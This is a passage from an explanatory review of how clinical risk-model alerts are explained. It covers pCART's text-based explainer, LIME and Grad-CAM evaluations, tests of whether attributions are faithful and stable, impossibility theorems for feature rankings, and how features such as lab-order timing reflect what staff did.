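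Some diseases have no single location to mark. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) describes a model for lung cancer screening with CT. Its developers considered Grad-CAM maps for other conditions, including calcium in the coronary arteries and widened airways, but the results were ambiguous because these changes are diffuse or subtle. They showed maps only for lung nodules, to avoid misleading readers. The ambiguous maps are the image version of a non-localising attribution. Sepsis affects the whole body, so it is more like the diffuse diseases than like a nodule.

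### Explaining a child's alert from the notes

The best-known attempt to explain children's alerts with highlighted text was made for a model that does not use text. The pediatric Calculated Assessment of Risk and Triage (pCART) estimates the risk that a child on a ward will move to intensive care within 12 hours. Its inputs are age, vital signs, the concentration of oxygen the child is breathing, a four-level rating of alertness, and laboratory results such as lactate and platelet count. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's podcast *A Novel Machine Learning Model to Predict PICU Transfer* (2022), Anoop Mayampurath, who led pCART's development, explains that his team left out the subjective items in older scores because one nurse might record a child as irritable and another might record the same child as consolable. Gradient boosting turns the inputs into a score from 0 to 100. If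 a child has had no lactate test, the software fills in the median for patients in similar wards.

*Predicting transfers to intensive care in children using CEWT* (McCaffery, Carey and colleagues, 2024) tested pCART on 11,010 admissions to a children's hospital in Chicago. pCART had an AUROC of 0.84, the highest of the four warning scores compared, but it had an advantage because it was developed at the same hospital. At the hospital's two alert thresholds, 85 and 92, its positive predictive values were 5% and 7% respectively.

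The pCART Explainer highlights phrases in a child's clinical notes, whereas an attribution of a pCART flag would divide the score among pCART's inputs. According to *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025), the Explainer's developers used 39,406 admissions to the American Family Children's Hospital in Wisconsin between 2009 and 2020. They trained a second model, a transformer, to use the notes from the 12 hours before each pCART score to predict whether pCART had flagged the child. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. An attention layer tied to the "at risk" label then selected the phrases to highlight. Mayampurath, Carey and colleagues had presented the idea at a conference in 2022, in *Explaining Alerts from a Pediatric Deterioration Prediction Model Using Clinical Text*.

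The second model had a c-statistic, or AUROC, of 0.805 on the test data. The highlighted phrases included "rapid breathing", "fall risk", "distension" and "grunting", and the paper describes them as having "excellent face validity".

The c-statistic of 0.805 measures how well the notes predict pCART's flags. It does not measure how many of the flagged children deteriorated, or whether the two models rely on the same evidence. pCART has no input for grunting (a noise children make when they are struggling to breathe), fall risk or a distended abdomen. It does use respiratory rate, which corresponds to "rapid breathing" in the notes, but it takes the recorded number regardless of how the notes describe the child's breathing. Even a c-statistic of 1 would not mean that the phrases were pCART's reasons, because the second model could reach it by learning how nurses describe the children whose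 measurements trigger a flag.

Suppose pCART flags a four-year-old mainly because of a heart rate of 190, and the notes mention grunting. Deleting "grunting" from the notes would not change the pCART score. If the 190 were a typing error for 109, correcting it might cancel the flag, but the second model would still highlight "grunting" because the notes had not changed. A nurse who took the highlight as the reason for the flag would examine the child's breathing and not check the heart rate.

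Face validity is a judgement that something looks right. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. The pCART Explainer's phrases are plausible, but they cannot be faithful to pCART. They might be faithful to the second model, although attention weights are weak evidence of that.

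Phrases from the notes may still be useful. Notes contain information about children that measurements lack, as *Integrating structured and unstructured data for timely prediction of bloodstream infection* found in 24,351 hospital encounters of children with central lines (tubes into a large vein). With sensitivity held at 85%, adding the notes to a model raised its positive predictive value from 5.6% to 11.3%. A faithful attribution shows what pCART took into account, whereas a phrase from the notes can give a doctor information that pCART did not use. For a doctor who has just started a shift and has 12 hours of notes to read, the phrase could be more helpful.

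However, the tool looks only for phrases that support the flag. The developers trained the second model to recognise flagged children, and if the positive predictive value in Wisconsin resembles the one in Chicago, more than nine in ten of the flags it learned from were wrong. It therefore learned which phrases are typical of flagged children, whether or not they went on to deteriorate. "Playing and eating well" would be the most useful phrase in the notes of a wrongly flagged child, but the tool is not designed to highlight it. A model trained on actual deterioration, with highlights for phrases that point either way, would be more useful.

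### Isolated words and broken sentences

Even when a model uses the notes, highlighting single words can explain its prediction poorly. Miok and colleagues collected the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each of their 20 kidney-stone summaries. The most frequent of these 200 words included "no", "and", "Your", numbers, and underscores left over from formatting. After the researchers removed such items, the list contained medical words such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera).

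The shorter list is easier to read, but it may describe the model less accurately. If the model responds to underscores, a hospital should know. The word "no" is often essential in a medical note, since "no grunting" means the opposite of "grunting". Both lists also break up phrases such as "chronic kidney disease", whose separate words are much less informative. Adding up the credit for a whole phrase or concept partly avoids this problem. *CHiRPE* (2026) describes a system that assesses psychosis risk from interview transcripts and organises its explanations by type of symptom. The 28 clinical experts who evaluated it strongly preferred these concept-based formats, especially a graph combined with a written summary. This finding, like those on the grouped displays in Zhejiang and Pittsburgh, was about preferences.

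LIME also has to score altered copies of a note, and deleting words at random produces text no clinician would write. Miok and colleagues showed this with an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain. Of 500 altered copies, 86 still received a probability above 0.75 for a long hospital stay. One of the 86 had lost most of its verbs, the word "kidney" and the name of the blood test.

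This demonstration has two weaknesses. The model was trained only on data from patients with kidney stones, so a note about a possible heart attack was unlike its training data even before any words were deleted. Some high scores may also be reasonable, because a copy that retains "65-year-old", "diabetes" and "chronic disease" still describes a patient likely to stay longer. The concern is still sound, because a model may respond as erratically to text with words missing as to impossible vital signs.

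Checking an explanation by deleting words has the same problem. *Learning to Explain* (2026) adds that a network may reach the same prediction in several ways, which was also the difficulty with deleting single codes in the palliative care model.

The kidney-stone researchers make two further criticisms of LIME, which they support more by argument than by measurement. LIME deletes words at random, so repeated runs can rank them differently, but the researchers did not report how much the rankings changed. They also argue that averaging over many altered copies dilutes the effect of an important phrase. If "chest pain" matters only as a pair and each word survives in half the copies, both are present in only a quarter of them, and the regression splits the effect between the two words. Their word-deletion results are consistent with this explanation, but overlapping information among the words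 could produce the same pattern.

Changing the explanation method can also change the highlights. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) cites earlier tests in which different methods marked different words even though the predicted label was the same. Real medical text usually has no known correct set of highlights for checking which method is right.

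### What tests on chest X-rays found

Researchers have tested image maps more thoroughly. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a check that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change completely. Some kinds of map barely changed. A map that mainly traces outlines in the image, such as the ribs and the edge of the heart, can look like an explanation even though those outlines are there whatever the weights are.

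Later results for Grad-CAM are mixed. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, reports that on chest X-rays Grad-CAM often fails tests of repeatability and of sensitivity to changed weights. Chapagai and colleagues found that it passed the sensitivity test. When they randomised only the final step of their convolutional network, the correlation between old and new maps fell to 0.03, and for a transformer it fell to −0.13. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, and the map could still point to the wrong place.

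Localisation benchmarks test where a map points by comparing it with radiologists' outlines. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings on radiographs from Stanford. The map's brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The maps' success rate varied widely between conditions. With the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for an enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. The heart is a large target in a predictable place, so a map could do well on it without being very precise.

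A map may miss on this benchmark because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relied on something outside the outline. The second kind of miss would help a clinician if it exposed wrong flags, and the same study tested whether it does. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital. For each flag, the researchers divided the share of the map's brightness inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the brightness is no more concentrated in the chest than elsewhere.

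For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. The measure ranked correct flags above wrong ones no better than chance at the training hospital (AUROC 0.48) and Stanford (0.49), but reached 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the network's score and the flag threshold did better at all three sites, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the map to a detector based on the network's confidence never improved the AUROC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

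The way the map is calculated helps explain this failure. A confident wrong flag arises when the network detects strong apparent evidence of disease, which usually lies in the chest, as it does when the flag is right. The measure could not distinguish the correct lobe from the wrong one, so a finer measure might reveal more. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps. Across 51 imaging studies that did involve clinicians, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found that maps and other attributions improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than they clearly improved clinicians' decisions.

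Newer models that answer questions about images in words are even harder to explain. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark to separate two reasons a map might miss the region that experts marked: the map is wrong, or the model didn't use that region. They asked six models whether a finding was present and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then used image-editing software to remove the finding from the marked region, and kept only the cases in which the model's answer flipped. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the cases in which the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 3,940 cases, the marked region had demonstrably determined the answer, so a faithful map should highlight it.

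The researchers scored 11 existing methods by the overlap between the highlighted and marked regions, as a percentage of the area they cover together. The table gives results for six methods, including the paper's new method, MedFocus, on direct yes/no answers about images from three collections.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
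| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention comes second in two columns, but it captured practically all of each marked region with very low precision, which suggests that it highlighted almost the entire image. Grad-CAM did even worse on two of the collections. The low scores are partly due to the cut-off that turns a graded map into a region. When the researchers tuned the cut-off for three of the methods, their averages rose to between 25% and 26%, still well below MedFocus's 38%.

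MedFocus attributes a model's answer to named parts of the anatomy instead of individual pixels. It outlines 11 regions, such as the left lung and the heart, blanks out one region or a preset combination at a time, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. This is single-feature removal applied to clinical groups of pixels. Its output, such as "cardiac silhouette", is easier to read than a heatmap, but it does not show which property of the heart mattered.

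The benchmark covers only the cases that are easiest to explain. For one general-purpose model, just 2.3% of the questions passed all the checks, and the researchers discarded every wrong answer at the start. The scores therefore do not measure how well any method explains a wrong flag.

The Chapagai figures came mostly from adults, with median ages of 48, 62 and 52 at the three sites, and the Hanoi radiographs came only from adults. A baby's heart normally takes up more of the width of the chest than an adult's, and the thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, can cast a shadow that resembles disease. A children's hospital that wants to display such maps would have to repeat the localisation and wrong-flag tests on its own patients, separately for infants and older children.

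## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

A hospital can test attributions before displaying them. An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves, and stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it or retrains the model. Neither property guarantees the other. Some image maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, so they were very stable but useless as descriptions of the network. An attribution that is exact for this year's model may be wrong for next year's.

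### Recompute with new random samples

The simplest test is to rerun the same software on the same child. With a fixed baseline, TreeSHAP returns identical numbers because it does no sampling. LIME and Kernel SHAP use sampling, so their numbers vary a little. An attribution fails the test if the features a clinician would see, or their order, change from run to run.

In the 4,000-feature example, ten features contribute 0.06 each and the other 3,990 about 0.0006 each. Suppose sampling leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.005 in every estimate. The ten large features will still rank highest, since even the lowest of their estimates will usually be about 0.05, but the order of the rest will be almost random. If one of them truly contributes 0.0012 and another 0.0006, the estimates will put them in the wrong order 47% of the time.

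A longer list makes this worse. With twenty lines, the bottom ten would be whichever small features happened to have the largest errors. Their estimates would be between about 0.015 and 0.019, roughly 25 to 30 times their true size, and another run would select a different ten. Reducing the error to 0.0003, half a typical small contribution, would take about 280 times as many samples. Adding up related features takes far fewer. If the errors are independent, 400 small features with a true total of 0.24 have a combined error of only about 0.1.

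Software could also report how much each attribution varies. *RoSHAP* (2026) proposes examining the full distribution of a feature's attributions across samples and resamples, because most earlier work has relied on averages or rankings.

### Change the baseline

A baseline drawn from a different population can change the list for good reasons, as it did for the infant whose heart rate was fast for a typical child but ordinary for an infant. To find errors, a developer should first redraw the baseline patients from the same population. This doesn't change the question, so the list should stay the same. If it changes, the software is using too few baseline patients.

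Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ran this check on a neural network trained on a public breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). They kept the network fixed and ran Kernel SHAP 20 times, each with a new random sample of baseline patients. With 50 patients per sample, 11% of the pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, and with 200 patients, 4% did.

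Replacing an all-ages baseline with an age-matched one is different, because it changes the question being asked. The failure in that case is not naming the comparison group on the display. Sometimes there is no clear way to tell which baseline is right. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tried two baselines for integrated gradients, one with every feature at its average and the other with every feature at its minimum. The average was generally the worse guide to how models respond to changes in a feature, but they saw no way of knowing this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

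### Compare methods

Different explanation methods often give different lists for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports frequent conflicts among six methods tested on four datasets and eight models. It also reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and that they had no principled way to resolve them.

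Agreement between explanation methods can be very low on medical data. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares how SHAP, LIME and permutation importance rank features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four public healthcare datasets. They found that LIME and SHAP agreed better than the other pairs they compared, though how closely they agreed depended on the dataset.

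Disagreement between methods proves an error only when they are meant to calculate the same thing. In the three-feature model, the Shapley value for a fast heart rate is 1.0 and single-feature removal gives 1.5, and both are correct. Permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy across many patients, so it need not match the division of one child's score. A stricter test is to run TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP on the same boosted trees, with the same baseline patients and the same way of filling in absent features. Any gap larger than the sampling error then indicates a fault in the software or its settings.

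Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because two methods that both score impossible records can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. For a model trained this way, agreement between explanations is not independent evidence that they are faithful.

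### Retrain the model

Hospitals retrain their models as new patients arrive, and two equally accurate versions can rely on different features. To test for this, a developer trains several versions, checks that they perform equally well, and explains each version's predictions for the same children. The attribution fails the test if the main reasons given for a child's prediction differ between versions.

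*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports on many models trained on resampled versions of data from Framingham, a long-running study of heart disease in adults. In one model, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors by SHAP value, but in some of the others they ranked last.

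The choice of training patients also affects the attribution. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* compares explanations of two models' predictions for the same patient with lung cancer. LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 when the training data had been balanced between outcomes, and 0.01 when they had not. Part of this gap may arise because a model trained on data in which cancer is rare predicts much lower probabilities, which shrinks every weight.

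*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP values for a logistic regression involve no randomness, so any variation between versions comes from the models, whereas LIME adds noise of its own. A model can also pass a stability test simply because the retrained versions are identical. In XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, the random seed has no effect if every tree uses all the patients and all the features. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 versions this way and got 50 identical rankings. When they trained each version on a different 80% of the patients, 45 of the 435 pairs became unstable.

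#### Why no ranking can have every desirable property

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem is about rankings of features, and it uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
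- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP, which concerns what the attributions add up to.

The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. Suppose one version of Hanna's model gives more credit to her latest heart rate than to her highest, and an equally good version does the reverse. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say the latest above the highest. A stable ranking keeps that order for both versions, so it is unfaithful to the second version. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful as long as two such versions exist.

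If two features are interchangeable in the data, and training is random with no built-in preference, each feature is equally likely to rank above the other. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In the breast cancer data, a measurement of tumour perimeter and one of tumour area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order reversed only 2% of the time. In a set of real loan records, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair mattered much more than the other.

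To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this measure, 52 of the 77 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Part of that difference arises because datasets with more features have many more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough. The paper also reports instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but the nine include one on software defects and one on the biodegradation of chemicals.

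Retraining a model usually changes its attributions more than sampling error does. When the researchers trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, 87% of pairs were unstable, compared with 11% when they kept one network and redrew the baseline patients. For retrained boosted trees, 37% of pairs were unstable when the patients being explained also varied, and 23% when they stayed the same.

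#### One child's attribution, and averages over models

The theorem and the survey are mainly about global rankings, which order features by their average importance across patients. Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for individual patients are at least as unstable on average. Their argument assumes that the gap in importance between two features is the same for an individual as for the population, which need not be true. A child with a temperature of 40.5 °C and a normal pulse may get the same order from every version of the model, even if the population ranking of temperature and pulse keeps changing. Individual explanations can still be unstable. In the researchers' simulation of a lender with 25 equally plausible models, the main reason for rejection depended on the model for 43% of rejected applicants. A hospital should therefore run the retraining test on individual flagged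 children as well as on population averages.

The proposed remedy is to average over models. Developers train about 25 versions, compute the average size of each feature's SHAP values in each version, and then average across versions. For each pair of features, they divide the mean difference by its standard error:

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of models)

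Suppose that, over 25 models, the attribution for the latest heart rate exceeds that for the highest heart rate by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02/(0.10/5) = 1.0, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the report should call the two features tied. Reporting ties makes the ranking more stable but leaves it incomplete. Twenty-five models are not always enough. For the least stable pair of features in the breast cancer data, the order still reversed 30% of the time when attributions were averaged over 25 models.

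Averaging attributions across the 25 models suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements tend to predict sepsis. It is less suitable for a nurse responding to a flag, because only one of those models raised it. If that model relies heavily on one faulty pulse reading and most of the others don't, the average will obscure the reading the nurse needs to check. An attribution for the model in use can be faithful and complete, and it stays the same until the hospital retrains the model. The nurse also doesn't much need to know whether the latest or the highest heart rate contributed more. Combining them into a single line for heart rate avoids having to rank them, and the nurse would take the same action.

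### Remove the top features

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features with the most credit should lower the score more than removing others. The usual test compares them with features chosen at random, and the attribution fails if removing its top features lowers the score no more than removing the random ones. The drop can be small even when an attribution passes. In the 4,000-feature example, assuming that the model simply adds up its features' contributions, removing the top ten lowers the log-odds by only 0.6 out of 3.0, but that is 80 times the average drop of about 0.0075 from removing ten random features. Removing the next ten would lower the log-odds by 0.006, the same as removing any other ten small features. A developer who removes features in blocks of ten can see where the ranking stops being useful and end the list there.

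In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on MIMIC-IV, a database of adult hospital records. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which gave nine combinations of model and task. For about 1,000 patients per task, they measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the features that an attribution method ranked as relevant, and then when they removed those it ranked as irrelevant. A good method produces a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second.

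| Method | Combinations in which it beat random highlighting |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

DeepLIFT is a faster relative of integrated gradients, and GIM was designed for language models. Gradient-weighted attention works only on networks with attention, so it was tested in just six combinations. It beat integrated gradients in four of them and ran about 15 times as fast. But the same type of method highlighted nearly everything in the chest X-ray benchmark, so one good result does not show that it will work elsewhere.

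LIME may have performed poorly partly because it had only 200 altered copies of each record to learn from. Fan and colleagues also call LIME and Kernel SHAP computationally infeasible, because Kernel SHAP would need an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 predictions in the mortality task, or about eight seconds per prediction. That speed is a serious obstacle for research on a whole population, but a hospital that explains only its flagged patients could manage it.

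A correct attribution can also fail a removal test, because the model may still get the same information from duplicates of the removed features. Removing all the features derived from one measurement together avoids this. The altered records may also be unlike any real patient's.

### Ask the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions such as SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, show how a model's output will change if an input changes. A nurse who sees that temperature added 1.0 to a child's score therefore cannot assume from this alone that the score will fall if the fever does.

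The table shows what two models add to the log-odds at different temperatures, with everything else unchanged.

| Temperature | Model A adds | Model B adds |
|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 38.0 °C | 0 | 1.0 |
| 38.5 °C | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 39.0 °C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 39.5 °C | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Model B might result if most of the very high fevers in the training data came from ordinary viral infections. For a child at 39 °C, with a baseline of 37 °C, both models give temperature an attribution of exactly 1.0. If the fever drops to 38.5 °C, the score falls by 0.5 in model A and rises by 0.5 in model B. The nurse cannot tell from the attribution which model the hospital uses.

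The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete has its SHAP meaning here. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. There are also two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a range of values around the patient's own, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
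2. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

The theorem applies to any rule that guesses, from the attribution alone, whether the score is rising or falling at the patient's value. The rule has a worst success rate over all models in which the score is rising, and another over all models in which it is falling. These two rates add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always guessing "rising" (1 + 0). The proof constructs pairs like A and B, which is possible because for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

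This is a worst-case result, so real models may not behave this way. To find out, the researchers trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and larger ones on three image datasets. None of the data came from patients. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions could predict either the direction of the resulting change in output or whether the output changed much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

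Integrated gradients did well in the removal tests on hospital records. This is compatible with the findings of Bilodeau and colleagues, who examined modest changes around the patient's current value. Removal takes a feature away altogether, which is close to what a comparison with a baseline measures.

Attributions work for some models and questions. In a linear model, a feature's weight is easy to recover from its attribution. If a heart rate 30 beats above the baseline contributes 0.60 to the log-odds, each beat adds 0.02, so a fall of 10 beats will lower the log-odds by 0.20. In any model that adds up separate functions of its features, a feature's attribution against a single baseline patient also gives the exact effect of returning that feature to its baseline value. The outputs of models A and B would both fall by 1.0 if the temperature returned to 37 °C.

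The theorem's assumptions exclude some of the inputs and models that hospitals use. The theorem does not cover yes/no features, because they have no range of nearby values, and many of the inputs in models with thousands of features are yes/no. Joint effects can still mislead for these features, as they did for heart rate in the three-feature model. Boosted trees change in jumps, so they do not strictly meet the flexibility assumption, but they can imitate models A and B closely enough for a nurse to make the same mistake.

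The remedy is to change the record and run the model again. Testing one change takes one run. To see the effect of many values of one feature, a developer can draw an individual conditional expectation curve. As *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes, the software varies that feature, holds the others fixed and plots the prediction. Such a curve would show that model B's prediction starts to fall above 38.5 °C.

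Answering every possible question this way soon takes too many runs. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. Finding such an effect with a probability of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, provided that the output never changes faster than the features do. Their formula gives five runs for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could search 3,000 of them together. A nurse usually has one specific doubt, which is much easier to test.

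A test that changes an input must specify the change precisely. Suppose the nurse suspects that Hanna's pulse of 158 was high only because she was screaming. If the software changes the latest heart rate to 125 but leaves the highest at 158, the inputs describe a child whose pulse came down, and the model may score her differently from a child whose pulse was never that high. To find out what the score would have been without the screaming, the software must replace the original reading and recalculate every feature derived from it. Entering 125 as a new reading instead shows how the model scores Hanna now, which is also useful.

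Developers can test a display the same way. They might take 100 past flags, set the measurement at the top of each list to a normal value for the child's age, and compare the change in score with what clinicians expected from the display. If the score often barely changes, or moves in the wrong direction, clinicians should not use the list to predict what would lower a child's risk.

### Look for signals that nobody suspected

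People also hope that explanations will expose spurious signals, meaning features that predict the outcome in the training data but have no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), partly on radiographs of children's hands, which doctors use to judge bone maturity. They added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks that learned to rely on it. In other versions, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For comparison, they trained normal networks that did not rely on these signals.

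The similarity score for a pair of maps ran from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. When a network relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, so the methods could find a visible signal. But maps from a normal network given the same tagged images still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

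A map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. On untagged radiographs, maps from the tag-reliant networks had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 with maps from normal networks for three of the methods, and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps from the first three methods did differ somewhat, but a hospital could not use this difference because it would have no normal network for comparison.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about spurious signals, were more doubtful but did not reject it, giving a median of 3 with each of three types of explanation. Among people who had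 been warned, the median fell to 2 only for those whose explanations measured how much the classifier relied on named concepts such as stripes.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, though the comparison also requires both faulty and normal models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for patterns across sets of images and several models. Individual maps can vary between training runs, but the method's correlations stayed largely stable. Such a search is for developers to run before a model goes into use, since a clinician sees one child at a time.

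To establish which of their networks relied on the tag, Adebayo and colleagues added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They did not use explanations for this step. They classed a network as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. A hospital can do the same with its own records. If someone suspects that a sepsis model relies on which building a child is in, a developer can change the building in a few thousand past records, rescore them and count how many flags appear or disappear. This shows clearly whether the model relies on the building, but a developer can only test for features that someone has thought to check.

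## What a large contribution does and does not say about the child

Suppose Hanna's attribution is faithful and stable. Compared with the average child in the department, her fast heart rate adds 1.0 to the log-odds, the blood culture order adds another 1.0, and everything else adds the remaining 0.5. Her doctor can be confident about how the model reached 4%, but still has to work out what, if anything, this means for Hanna.

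### Causes in the model and causes in the child

A contribution describes cause and effect inside the software. Entering 158 instead of an average heart rate raised the score. This does not mean that the fast heart rate is making Hanna ill, or that slowing it would help her. If she has sepsis, the infection is causing the fast heart rate. Paracetamol may lower her temperature and slow her pulse, and the score could then fall below the threshold while the infection gets worse.

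The difference is clearer for treatments such as norepinephrine, which doctors give to raise blood pressure in patients in shock, whose circulation is failing. Hardt and colleagues point out that the drug therefore accompanies a high risk of death while reducing that risk. A model trained on past records might add 0.8 to the predicted log-odds of death for a patient on norepinephrine. That figure would correctly describe the model, but stopping the drug could kill the patient, even though it might well lower the score.

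Hardt and colleagues therefore left drugs out of their explanations and used only an approved list of laboratory tests and vital signs. This keeps some misleading lines off the screen, but it also hides whatever the drugs contributed to the alert.

Even a normal measurement can raise a score. In the same intensive-care data, mostly from adults, a tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml, which is normal for an adult, was associated with high risk. This is partly because staff recorded tidal volume only for patients with a breathing tube, who are generally sicker. But 500 ml was associated with higher risk even among those patients. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver a target volume, commonly 500 ml, or a target pressure, in which case the volume varies more. They choose a target volume more often in serious cases and may switch to a target pressure as the patient improves.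 A recorded 500 ml therefore tends to indicate a patient who has not been switched.

Narrowing the baseline to ventilated patients removes only the first effect. A doctor who read "tidal volume 500 ml, +0.6" as a sign of a lung problem might change a setting that was fine. Children's tidal volumes are smaller and depend on body size, but the choice of ventilator mode could affect their records in the same way.

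### Features that record what staff did

The tidal volume is partly a process signal, because it reflects a decision by staff as well as the patient's condition. Laboratory orders are a better-studied example. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed 272 types of test in 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. The patients' mean age was 43.8, so the results mostly describe adults. For 233 of the tests (86%), the mere existence of an order was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, they were less likely to die.

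The timing of a test order can matter a lot. A normal white cell count is usually reassuring, but patients with a normal count ordered at an unusual time often did no better, or much worse, than patients with an abnormal count ordered at an ordinary time.

| Normal count | Three-year survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
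| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 a.m. unless they think the patient is sick. The hour stands in for whatever led the doctor to order the test, including an examination that may never have been recorded as a number, and does no harm itself. Of the 174 tests whose timing or result improved predictions, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%).

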